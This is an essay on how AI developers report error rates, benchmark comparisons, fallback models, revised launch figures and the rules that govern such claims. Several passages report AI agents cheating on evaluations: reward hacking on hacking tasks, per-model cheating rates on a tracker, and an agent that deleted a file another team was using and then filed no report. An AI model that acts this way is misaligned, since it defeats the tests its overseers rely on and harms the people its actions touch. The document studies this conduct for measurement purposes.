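Even the previous model can be an unfair comparator. On one cybersecurity test in OpenAI's launch table, Astra has a success rate of 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that Sol's score is an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers using the model at its maximum setting would not face. When Sol hit fewer limits, it scored 11.5%, so Astra's advantage was closer to threefold. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but it left the 5.5% in the table, and most readers will not read the footnote. Choosing test questions that the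 old model failed can also exaggerate an improvement, even when both models run under the same conditions.

Comparing a chatbot with a search engine requires deciding whether the search engine's answer is the AI summary at the top of the page, the first link, or whatever a person concludes after reading several results. AI summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR and NewsGuard's test, so a developer could make its chatbot look better by comparing it with them. The fairest test would probably be to give people a fixed time to answer questions with each tool and then mark their answers, though this would cost far more than running a script.

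STARD's item on hypotheses applies here too, so a developer should name its main comparator before the test. Medical researchers often fail to do this. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 studies that compared tests and found that 36 did not state the comparison as an objective or hypothesis. In 40 of the 59 studies where blinding was relevant, it was unclear whether the people interpreting one test already knew the results of another.

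### Human professionals

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's error rate. A rate of 4% is worse than that of professionals who make mistakes 1% of the time, but better than that of professionals who make them 15% of the time. In a fair comparison, people and models answer the same questions, and graders apply the same rubric to both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. Authorship is hard to hide because models often write longer answers with fewer typing errors. If the rubric rewards completeness, a model that writes three pages will tend to beat a doctor who writes three sentences, which is one reason to adjust scores for length, as OpenAI does on HealthBench Professional.

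Human baselines also tend to be small. The one for Watson & Holmes, for example, came from only five people. Suppose a model beats all five professionals in a random sample of their profession. Even if 45% of the profession were better than the model, there would be a 5% chance that the sample included none of them, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. The developer therefore couldn't confidently rule out that nearly half of the profession would beat its model. If the model beat all 50 professionals in a larger sample, that share would fall from 45% to 6%. Asking the original five more questions would measure their performance more precisely but reveal little about the rest of the profession.

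Developers should also say which people and which system they compared. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a December 2025 study, conducted with Stanford, of penetration testing, in which testers attack a working network to find its weaknesses. It reports that purpose-built AI agents "can outperform most human cybersecurity professionals" at a fraction of the cost. A company that gives the same job to a general-purpose agent may get worse results. An agent could also find more weaknesses than professionals do while filing many false reports that a person then has to check, so the comparison should include false alarms as well as successes.

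Many professionals will use a model rather than compete with it, and neither error rate alone predicts how well they will do together. Suppose a tax adviser gets 5% of questions wrong and a model gets 4% wrong. If the adviser checks the model's answers, catches 60% of its errors and spoils 0.5% of its right answers, the combined error rate is

$$0.04 \times 0.40 + 0.96 \times 0.005 = 2.1\%$$

An adviser and a model together can make fewer errors than either would alone. But if the adviser has come to trust the model and catches only 10% of its errors, the combined error rate is 4.1%, slightly worse than the model's own. A developer that advertises its model as an assistant should therefore measure the error rate of the model and its user together, preferably after people have used the model long enough to get complacent.

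### Running a rival's model fairly

A developer that publishes error rates for competitors' models has little incentive to get the best results from those models, and its engineers may not know how. This is a serious objection because settings can change error rates a lot. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on the same 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the basic prompt to 8.5% with the strictest warning against it, but four models cheated more when told not to. Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not necessarily neutral, since it may lower one model's error rate and raise another's.

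OpenAI tested whether models take harmful actions when using a computer. To make what it called a fair comparison, it ran them in a generic setup based on tools that both OpenAI and Anthropic offer to developers, without the extra protections in its own products. The error rates were 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the two companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed, and that Codex users would never encounter its unprotected setup.

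With Auto-review on, OpenAI's rates were 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. The table has no equivalent figures for Claude with Anthropic's protections. The generic setup would suit a researcher studying the models themselves, but a customer choosing between products would want the rates for each product as sold. Developers could report both if they asked their rivals which settings to use.

Astra's hallucination row leaves the rival columns empty, which avoids the problem but gives customers no comparison. An imperfect comparison is usually more useful, provided the developer publishes its prompts, tools, limits and software versions. Without those details, it is little better than an advertisement. Publishing them gives the rival every reason to check the result, and the rival can run its own test if it finds a mistake.

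### Gray Swan's tracker

An outside tester has less reason to favour any one developer. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the prompt injection test in OpenAI's Astra card, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly reports results on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by exploiting a loophole. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

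| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, and one or two odd tasks can't explain its result. The order near the top is much less certain, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its average, more than the gap between Astra and the two Claude models. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or close to Gemini 4 Neon's.

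According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats can't make up for having only 25 scenarios. The company could learn more from the existing results by comparing models scenario by scenario, as in the paired example above. That would help less with models that rarely cheat, because they would tie at zero in most scenarios. Telling them apart would take more scenarios, preferably ones in which good models sometimes fail.

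The rates also describe tasks that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, so customers shouldn't expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat on 62.8% of their own tasks. But models cheat in other tests too, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Google's newest models do worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on reward hacking but are among the strongest against prompt injection, so each company could truthfully advertise the benchmark on which it does best.

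Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to spot a badly written scenario or a grading mistake. It also has commercial ties to the firms it ranks, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It advertises its services under the heading "The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship". Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data for each model and environment for free. It could go further by letting an auditor with no AI developers as clients examine the private scenarios and a random sample of the graded runs.

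## Excluded answers, changed settings and revised numbers

Two models given the same questions may not answer all of them. A model may refuse, a connection may time out, or a different model may answer instead, and the developer has to decide how to count those questions. Medical researchers face the same decision when a patient drops out or a scan is unreadable.

### Accounting for every question

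Bossuyt and colleagues now expect every report of a diagnostic accuracy study to include STARD's flow diagram. The diagram shows how many participants were lost at each step, how many of the rest had positive, negative and inconclusive results, and the final diagnoses in each group. The numbers have to add up, so readers can see if any participants are missing.

The same accounting works for a language model. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions, and its safety filters block 100 of them. A fallback, a second model that takes over blocked requests, answers 80 of those, and the other 20 end in refusals.

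| Outcome | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered | 900 | 36 |
| The fallback model answered | 80 | 12 |
| Refused | 20 | None |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 |

These counts support at least four error rates:

| What counts as a failure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, among the model's own answers | 36 of 900 | 4.0% |
| Wrong answers, among all answers | 48 of 980 | 4.9% |
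| Wrong answers and refusals, among all questions | 68 of 1,000 | 6.8% |
| Wrong answers by the model, and every question it didn't answer itself | 136 of 1,000 | 13.6% |

A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the 4.9% figure, while a company that needs every question answered correctly needs the 6.8% figure. The 4.0% figure measures the model alone, but only on questions that its filters let through.

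Leaving out the blocked questions can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 45 wrong. Its 4.5% error rate looks worse than the first model's 4.0%. But if 18 of those errors were on the 100 questions that the first model's filters blocked, the second model made only 27 errors on the other 900, an error rate of 3.0%.

Exclusions can change medical results just as much. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of heart scans, 78 of the 285 blood vessels were unreadable. Including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%.

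*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends adding a third row to the two-by-two table for indeterminate results and counting each of them as an error, an approach called "intention to diagnose". The paper cites a meta-analysis of heart scans in which the area under the curve was 0.93 with this approach and 0.96 to 0.99 with other ways of handling indeterminate results. Counting them all as errors may be too harsh. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same 26 studies with a statistical model of the unreadable scans, and its estimates were close to those from excluding them. A developer that publishes the counts doesn't have to choose between these rules, because readers can apply either one.

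Medical researchers often don't explain how they handled indeterminate test results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles in one radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% did so.

### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screen every prompt. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, the filters look for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged prompts. Most evaluators use the API, the interface for programmers, where a flagged prompt gets a refusal unless the customer has turned on the fallback to the older model.

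Artificial Analysis (2026) switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8 and credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and came first. The fallback took over in about 8% of tasks across the index and 9% of questions in AA-Omniscience, so the published hallucination rate for Fable 5 partly describes Opus 4.8. Anthropic had stated that the fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions. These figures can all be right, because the benchmarks contain many science questions and a session is not the same unit as a task.

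Vals AI, another benchmarking company, also used the fallback, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). But it published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The Batch reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, which moved it from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same runs, about two in five of the right answers credited to Fable 5 in the first score came from Opus 4.8.

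Yet Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A law firm could reasonably ignore the fallback, but a biology department that relied on the overall score would be badly wrong about which model it was getting.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, compared models in two ways. On tasks that Fable 5 completed without help, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On all tasks, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%. Reporting both is the best of the three approaches for comparing models, because it covers the tasks that one model's filters let through as well as the full set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, didn't produce a verified score because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation wouldn't expose its private questions.

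By September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Vals AI was publishing the number of affected tasks too. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, and that the score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% if those tasks counted as failures. Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successes, so Fable 5.1 succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. The same runs can therefore be scored as 42%, 23% or 11%, depending on whether the tasks with fallback help are excluded, included as scored or counted as failures. Readers can calculate the 42% only because Vals AI published the number of affected tasks.

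Artificial Analysis still counted the fallback's answers in September but changed the unit, reporting that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). Readers can't compare this with June's 8% of tasks, so they can't tell whether the fallback was used less often.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra handles refusals in three ways. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it let Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. For two other tests, it used scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Each choice is defensible, and OpenAI discloses all of them in footnotes, but a reader of the Fable 5.1 column would assume that all the scores come from one product.

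### How Astra's launch figures changed

OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the hallucination rates had changed in between:

| Copy of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
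| 4 September, when Forlini's article appeared | 4.2% | 12.2% |

A copy from 3:11 p.m. still showed the 4.2%, so most early readers of the working post probably saw the 2%. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's with the original numbers and 4.7 times with the replacements, even though the gap narrowed from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

Scores also changed on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. Astra stayed at 97.6%, so its lead briefly looked much larger. These scores would all fit a test with 41 questions, on which Fable 5.1's ten-point drop would be a difference of four answers. The English post now lists 87.8% for Fable 5.1 again. It lists the same score for the older Fable 5, but OpenAI's Latvian version of the post lists 90.2% for that model.

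Not every change helped Astra. Two Claude models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, and Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The table now shows 5.5% again. OpenAI had told Forlini that it was considering this change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

OpenAI wouldn't say why it had taken the post down, but denied any connection with the scores. It attributed differences of a few points to the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the surrounding software and the particular run. A spokesperson told Forlini that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance".

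OpenAI seems to have replaced the hallucination rates with a second set of results, perhaps from another setting, grader or set of questions, and then restored the first. Both models' rates fell by two to three points together and then returned to exactly their original values, down to the decimals, which random variation between runs doesn't convincingly explain. Nobody outside the company can tell which set was better.

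Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who complained that the system card left out the number of test items, pointed out that a company can rerun its tests quickly and that higher scores help its marketing. Without the number of items, readers can't tell whether chance could explain a lower error rate. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would mean 11 fewer errors on a 500-item test, which chance could just barely produce, but 110 fewer on a 5,000-item test, which it could not.

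Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that late updates to scores didn't surprise him, because the checkpoint, the computing allowance, the test software and the grader are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He is probably right, and some of the changes made Astra look worse, which is evidence that OpenAI wasn't simply trying to flatter it. But Chen also wants companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI's launch post has no change log, so without the archived copies readers would not have known that it once gave a hallucination rate other than 4.2%.

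### Change logs

OpenAI keeps a change log for Astra's system card. The 22 September entry gives the reason for correcting the misconfigured HealthBench test but not the old scores. The launch post still lists Astra's HealthBench Professional score as 63.4, while the card lists 64.7. Sol's score is 60.5 in both. The 63.4 is probably the uncorrected score. If so, the mistake had made Astra look slightly worse, and OpenAI corrected the card but not the more widely read post.

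Anthropic's changelog for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, is better. After improving its method for detecting cheating, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% and its best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic explains that the new method flagged three more BrowseComp answers, which the company marked wrong instead of rerunning the test, and that it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration. For a version with several agents, Anthropic reran 11 flagged problems, and eight of the answers were still correct.

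These corrections show that a useful log entry takes only a few lines. It needs the date, the old and new values, the reason for the change, and whether the developer also rechecked the other models in the comparison. Developers should keep such a log for launch posts as well as system cards. Because these corrections are tiny, they don't show how openly Anthropic would handle an embarrassing one.

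### The tested model and the product

STARD's item 10a calls for a description of the index test "in sufficient detail to allow replication". For a language model, that includes its tools and system prompt as well as its name. OpenAI notes in its launch post that it ran the tests in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its tools and system prompt are different. Two models can also share a name, as the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode is slightly different from the one in the table.

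The differences can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Forlini reports that Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. OpenAI published the higher score and says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely. That may be true, but the failure rate was 0.1% with one harness and 37% with the other, a far bigger gap than most developers announce between successive models.

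Anthropic states that all tests in the Opus 4.6 card used the final snapshot, the version that the public gets, unless it specifies otherwise. For many dangerous-capability tests, it instead reports the score of whichever snapshot scored highest. This is sensible for a safety test, where the highest score is the most worrying. In an advertisement, the same practice would make the model look better than it is, as does choosing the highest-scoring effort setting after seeing the results.

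Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a suspected mismatch. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted its scores by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. No single model had therefore produced all the scores, though each score may have been accurate for the model tested.

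### Metrics that disappear

A developer can also leave out whole tests. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the developer runs both on 20 tests. By chance, the new model will score higher on about ten. If the developer publishes only those ten, readers will see the new model win every time. A reader who assumed that the developer had chosen the ten in advance would put the chance of winning them all by luck at 1 in 1,024.

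Dropping a metric from one card to the next can hide a regression in the same way. Readers could see the apparent decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 only because OpenAI published both models' rates on production-like prompts. Without that measurement, they couldn't see a similar decline between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 if there were one. There is no evidence that one occurred, and Astra did better than Sol on the flagged conversations.

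Developers do have good reasons to retire tests. According to the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its graders, policies and datasets change. OpenAI is right to warn readers about this, but it means they can't replace a missing result with a score from an old card.

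When a developer replaces a test, it should run the new model on both the old and new versions once and publish both results. OpenAI did part of this in September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, with a note in the main text.

### Evidence of selective reporting

Recent studies show that developers report little about their tests, but they don't show that developers systematically hide bad results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to check it against. For the 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the outsiders' entries filled an average of 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries filled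 0.0%. Part of the database comes from automated conversion and leaderboards, so developers may have published some of the missing details elsewhere.

When outsiders repeat a test, they sometimes get lower scores. In a 2023 example given in *GardenBench* (2026), Google's paper on its Gemini models reported 71.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but outside researchers measured 65.22%. Different prompts or settings could explain such a gap without any dishonesty.

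A developer may also be involved in creating the test. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that the partners kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the benchmark. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the questions. STARD's item 30, on funding and the role of funders, would have required disclosure.

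The best contrary evidence comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they hadn't. If developers trained for the benchmarks they publish, or published only flattering scores, their models should look stronger on the first group. The study found no statistically significant sign of this, which makes wholesale manipulation of capability scores less likely. But with only 19 benchmarks it could have missed a modest effect, and because it measured capabilities, it provides little evidence about error rates that developers never publish.

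### Registering an evaluation in advance

Medicine's main defence against selective reporting is registration. Before a study starts, researchers describe it in a public, dated registry, including the outcome they will measure, so that readers can later compare the plan with the paper. In 2005, a committee of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication for clinical trials (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015, *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*). Bossuyt and colleagues added registration to STARD in 2015.

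Compliance has been poor. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled earlier surveys and found that researchers had registered about half of trials. In the surveys that checked timing, they had registered only 16% in advance. Studies of diagnostic tests do worse because journals encouraged registration for them but didn't require it, according to *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*. Only one of the 114 radiology articles gave a registration number.

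Researchers also depart from their plans. *Discrepancy review* cites meta-analyses of more than 6,000 publications, which estimated that 29% to 37% of registered studies had a discrepancy in their main outcome. Reviewers could count these discrepancies only because the studies had been registered.

An AI developer could register the model version, effort setting, questions, grader, main comparator and treatment of refusals. If OpenAI had done this for its hallucination benchmark, readers could have checked whether the 4.2% or the 2% followed the plan. Registration would not make the questions representative or the grader accurate.

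If a model changes until the last moment, the developer can amend its plan, as long as it dates and explains each amendment. If publishing the questions would spoil the test, the developer could lodge them privately with an outside body, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change without revealing the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which reviews how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, recommends a mild version of such a plan. Developers would publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and could still revise their interpretation later.

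Speed is a harder problem, because a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. Researchers can't easily run a clinical trial in secret and register it afterwards, because a trial takes months or years. A standing commitment would be harder to game. The developer would name a small set of error rates, publish them for every major model in the same format, and give notice before dropping any of these rates. It could still tune its models to those tests, but it couldn't choose which results to publish after seeing them.

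## What the law requires and what regulators have punished

A commitment to publish the same error rates for every model is voluntary, and a developer can abandon it when the rates get worse. The EU's AI Act, the EU code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 do not require any developer to publish a hallucination rate for a general chatbot. But American regulators have acted against companies whose published figures they considered false or unsupported.

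### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024). Paxton's office found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The office did not give its own estimate of the rate in the announcement.

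Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company argued that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations on a scale of severity, not whether its products were safe. It added that the industry has no common scale for this kind of summary. This is true, but it makes it more important for a company to publish its own scale.

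Under its settlement with the Texas attorney general, Pieces must disclose "the meaning or definition" of any metric it advertises and how the company calculated it, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products, but it paid no penalty.

A definition would have helped the hospitals, because "1 per 100,000" has no stated unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 per 100,000 summaries, about 54 would contain a severe hallucination. If the rate were per statement and each summary made 20 statements, there would be about 1,080 severe hallucinations. The hospitals would also need to know what Pieces counted as severe and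 how often the summaries contained errors it considered less serious.

### What it takes to support 1 in 100,000

By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it found one, it would need to check about 474,000. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries against patients' records would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one person working full time.

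The product would also have to be much better than advertised to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of severe hallucinations were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, it would still have a 78% chance of producing at least one in 300,000 outputs. For an 80% chance of producing none, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 1.3 million.

These figures assume that the checkers notice every severe hallucination. If they catch only 80%, the company needs 375,000 clean outputs instead of 300,000. A more practical approach would be to have a model screen the summaries and clinicians check the ones it flags. The company could plant severe errors in some summaries to measure how many the model misses, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

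Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, but the public accounts of the case don't establish how many it checked. A company that can't check 300,000 summaries can still publish an honest figure that a hospital could use, though it would be less impressive in an advertisement. If it checked 20,000 summaries and found no severe hallucinations, it could report that result with an upper limit of about 1 in 6,700 for the rate of severe hallucinations.

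### Workado

In the second case, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The test results were public, but the company had advertised the wrong ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a proposed settlement in April 2025 and made it final that August.

The FTC's *Complaint* traces the 98.3% to test results posted online by students in Norway, who had trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They had used research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado took their accuracy figure for academic text and applied it to a product that it sold mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the only AI text in the students' training data came from ChatGPT. Workado did no tests of its own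 under these conditions.

The students had tested non-academic text too. Their best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. In its press release, the FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but this is the detector's sensitivity. The difference matters. If both figures came from a single test with 500 texts of each kind, the results would have been:

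| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 266 | 21 | 287 |
| Not flagged | 234 | 479 | 713 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, the detector's specificity would be about 96%. It would wrongly flag 21 of the 500 human writers, while a coin toss would flag about 250. The FTC's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know if software will recognise AI-written copy, but a student accused of cheating would care much more about how often it wrongly flags human writers. The FTC called 53% the accuracy rate but left out the results for human-written text, so its own figure was misleading too.

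### The evidence that Workado must keep

The FTC's final *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence." The evidence must be timely, and Workado must have it each time it makes a claim. A similar rule for chatbots would make it risky to keep advertising an error rate after changing the model.

Workado must keep its test protocols, any amendments to them and its reasons for choosing its metrics. It must also keep the test data, with records of their sources and the proportion of each class, and document how it kept training data out of the test. It must record why the test data suit the product's expected uses, a justification that the 98.3% figure lacked. The order mentions confusion matrices, another name for two-by-two tables. Workado must also keep any test results or complaints that cast doubt on a claim.

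This is close to a STARD report, except that Workado doesn't have to publish it. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement about the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. That provision is missing from both the proposed order (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) and the final order, though both still mention it by name. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its detectors' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the existing terms were adequate.

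The order binds only Workado, and only for AI detection tools. But the FTC brought the case under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which also covers a chatbot developer's claims about hallucination. How much evidence such a developer would need is unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

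### The EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further by requiring some companies to state an accuracy figure whether or not they advertise one. The instructions for a high-risk AI system must declare its accuracy and the metrics used (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

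The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must give the accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers (the organisations using the system) can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must give performance for particular groups of people and information about the test data. The maker of a recruitment tool could therefore have to disclose that the tool is less accurate on CVs in some languages than in others.

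Neither article mentions the number of test cases, a confidence interval or the grader. The European Commission's *Recital 74* urges providers to communicate the figures without misleading statements, but a recital explains a law and creates no separate duty. Technical standards could supply these details, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

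Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules, which were due to apply to the first group of high-risk systems in August 2026. It published the amending regulation in its Official Journal in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Articles 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

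A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could use it to screen job applicants. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the same model would normally have to declare the tool's accuracy, but the chatbot's users would not learn from that declaration how often the chatbot gets facts wrong.

### General-purpose models and SB 53

The AI Act's chapter on the models behind chatbots has applied since August 2025. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the technical documentation that developers must prepare. For most models, this includes architecture, training data and energy use, but not evaluation results. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also document their evaluation results, criteria and metrics. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request, but the annex doesn't require them to publish it.

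The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers may show compliance by other means, and that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories were only "encouraged to consider" making their documentation public. The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk and mainly covers dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer could therefore follow it closely without reporting how often its chatbot invents citations.

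California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must cover the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, among other things. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

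SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Ordinary factual errors fall outside this definition, even an error such as a wrong drug dose that kills a patient. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not inflated claims about factual accuracy.

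| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires about errors | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy and metrics | Deployers |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models | Evaluation results, only for models with systemic risk | Authorities, on request |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | No published hallucination rate | Mainly authorities and companies building on the model |
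| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, only from large developers | The public |

### Inquiries, lawsuits and auditors in 2026

US authorities have started to examine the largest developers, but mostly over safety. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Error rates are not among the reported subjects, but the FTC could pursue them because it is using the same power over unfair or deceptive practices that it used against Workado.

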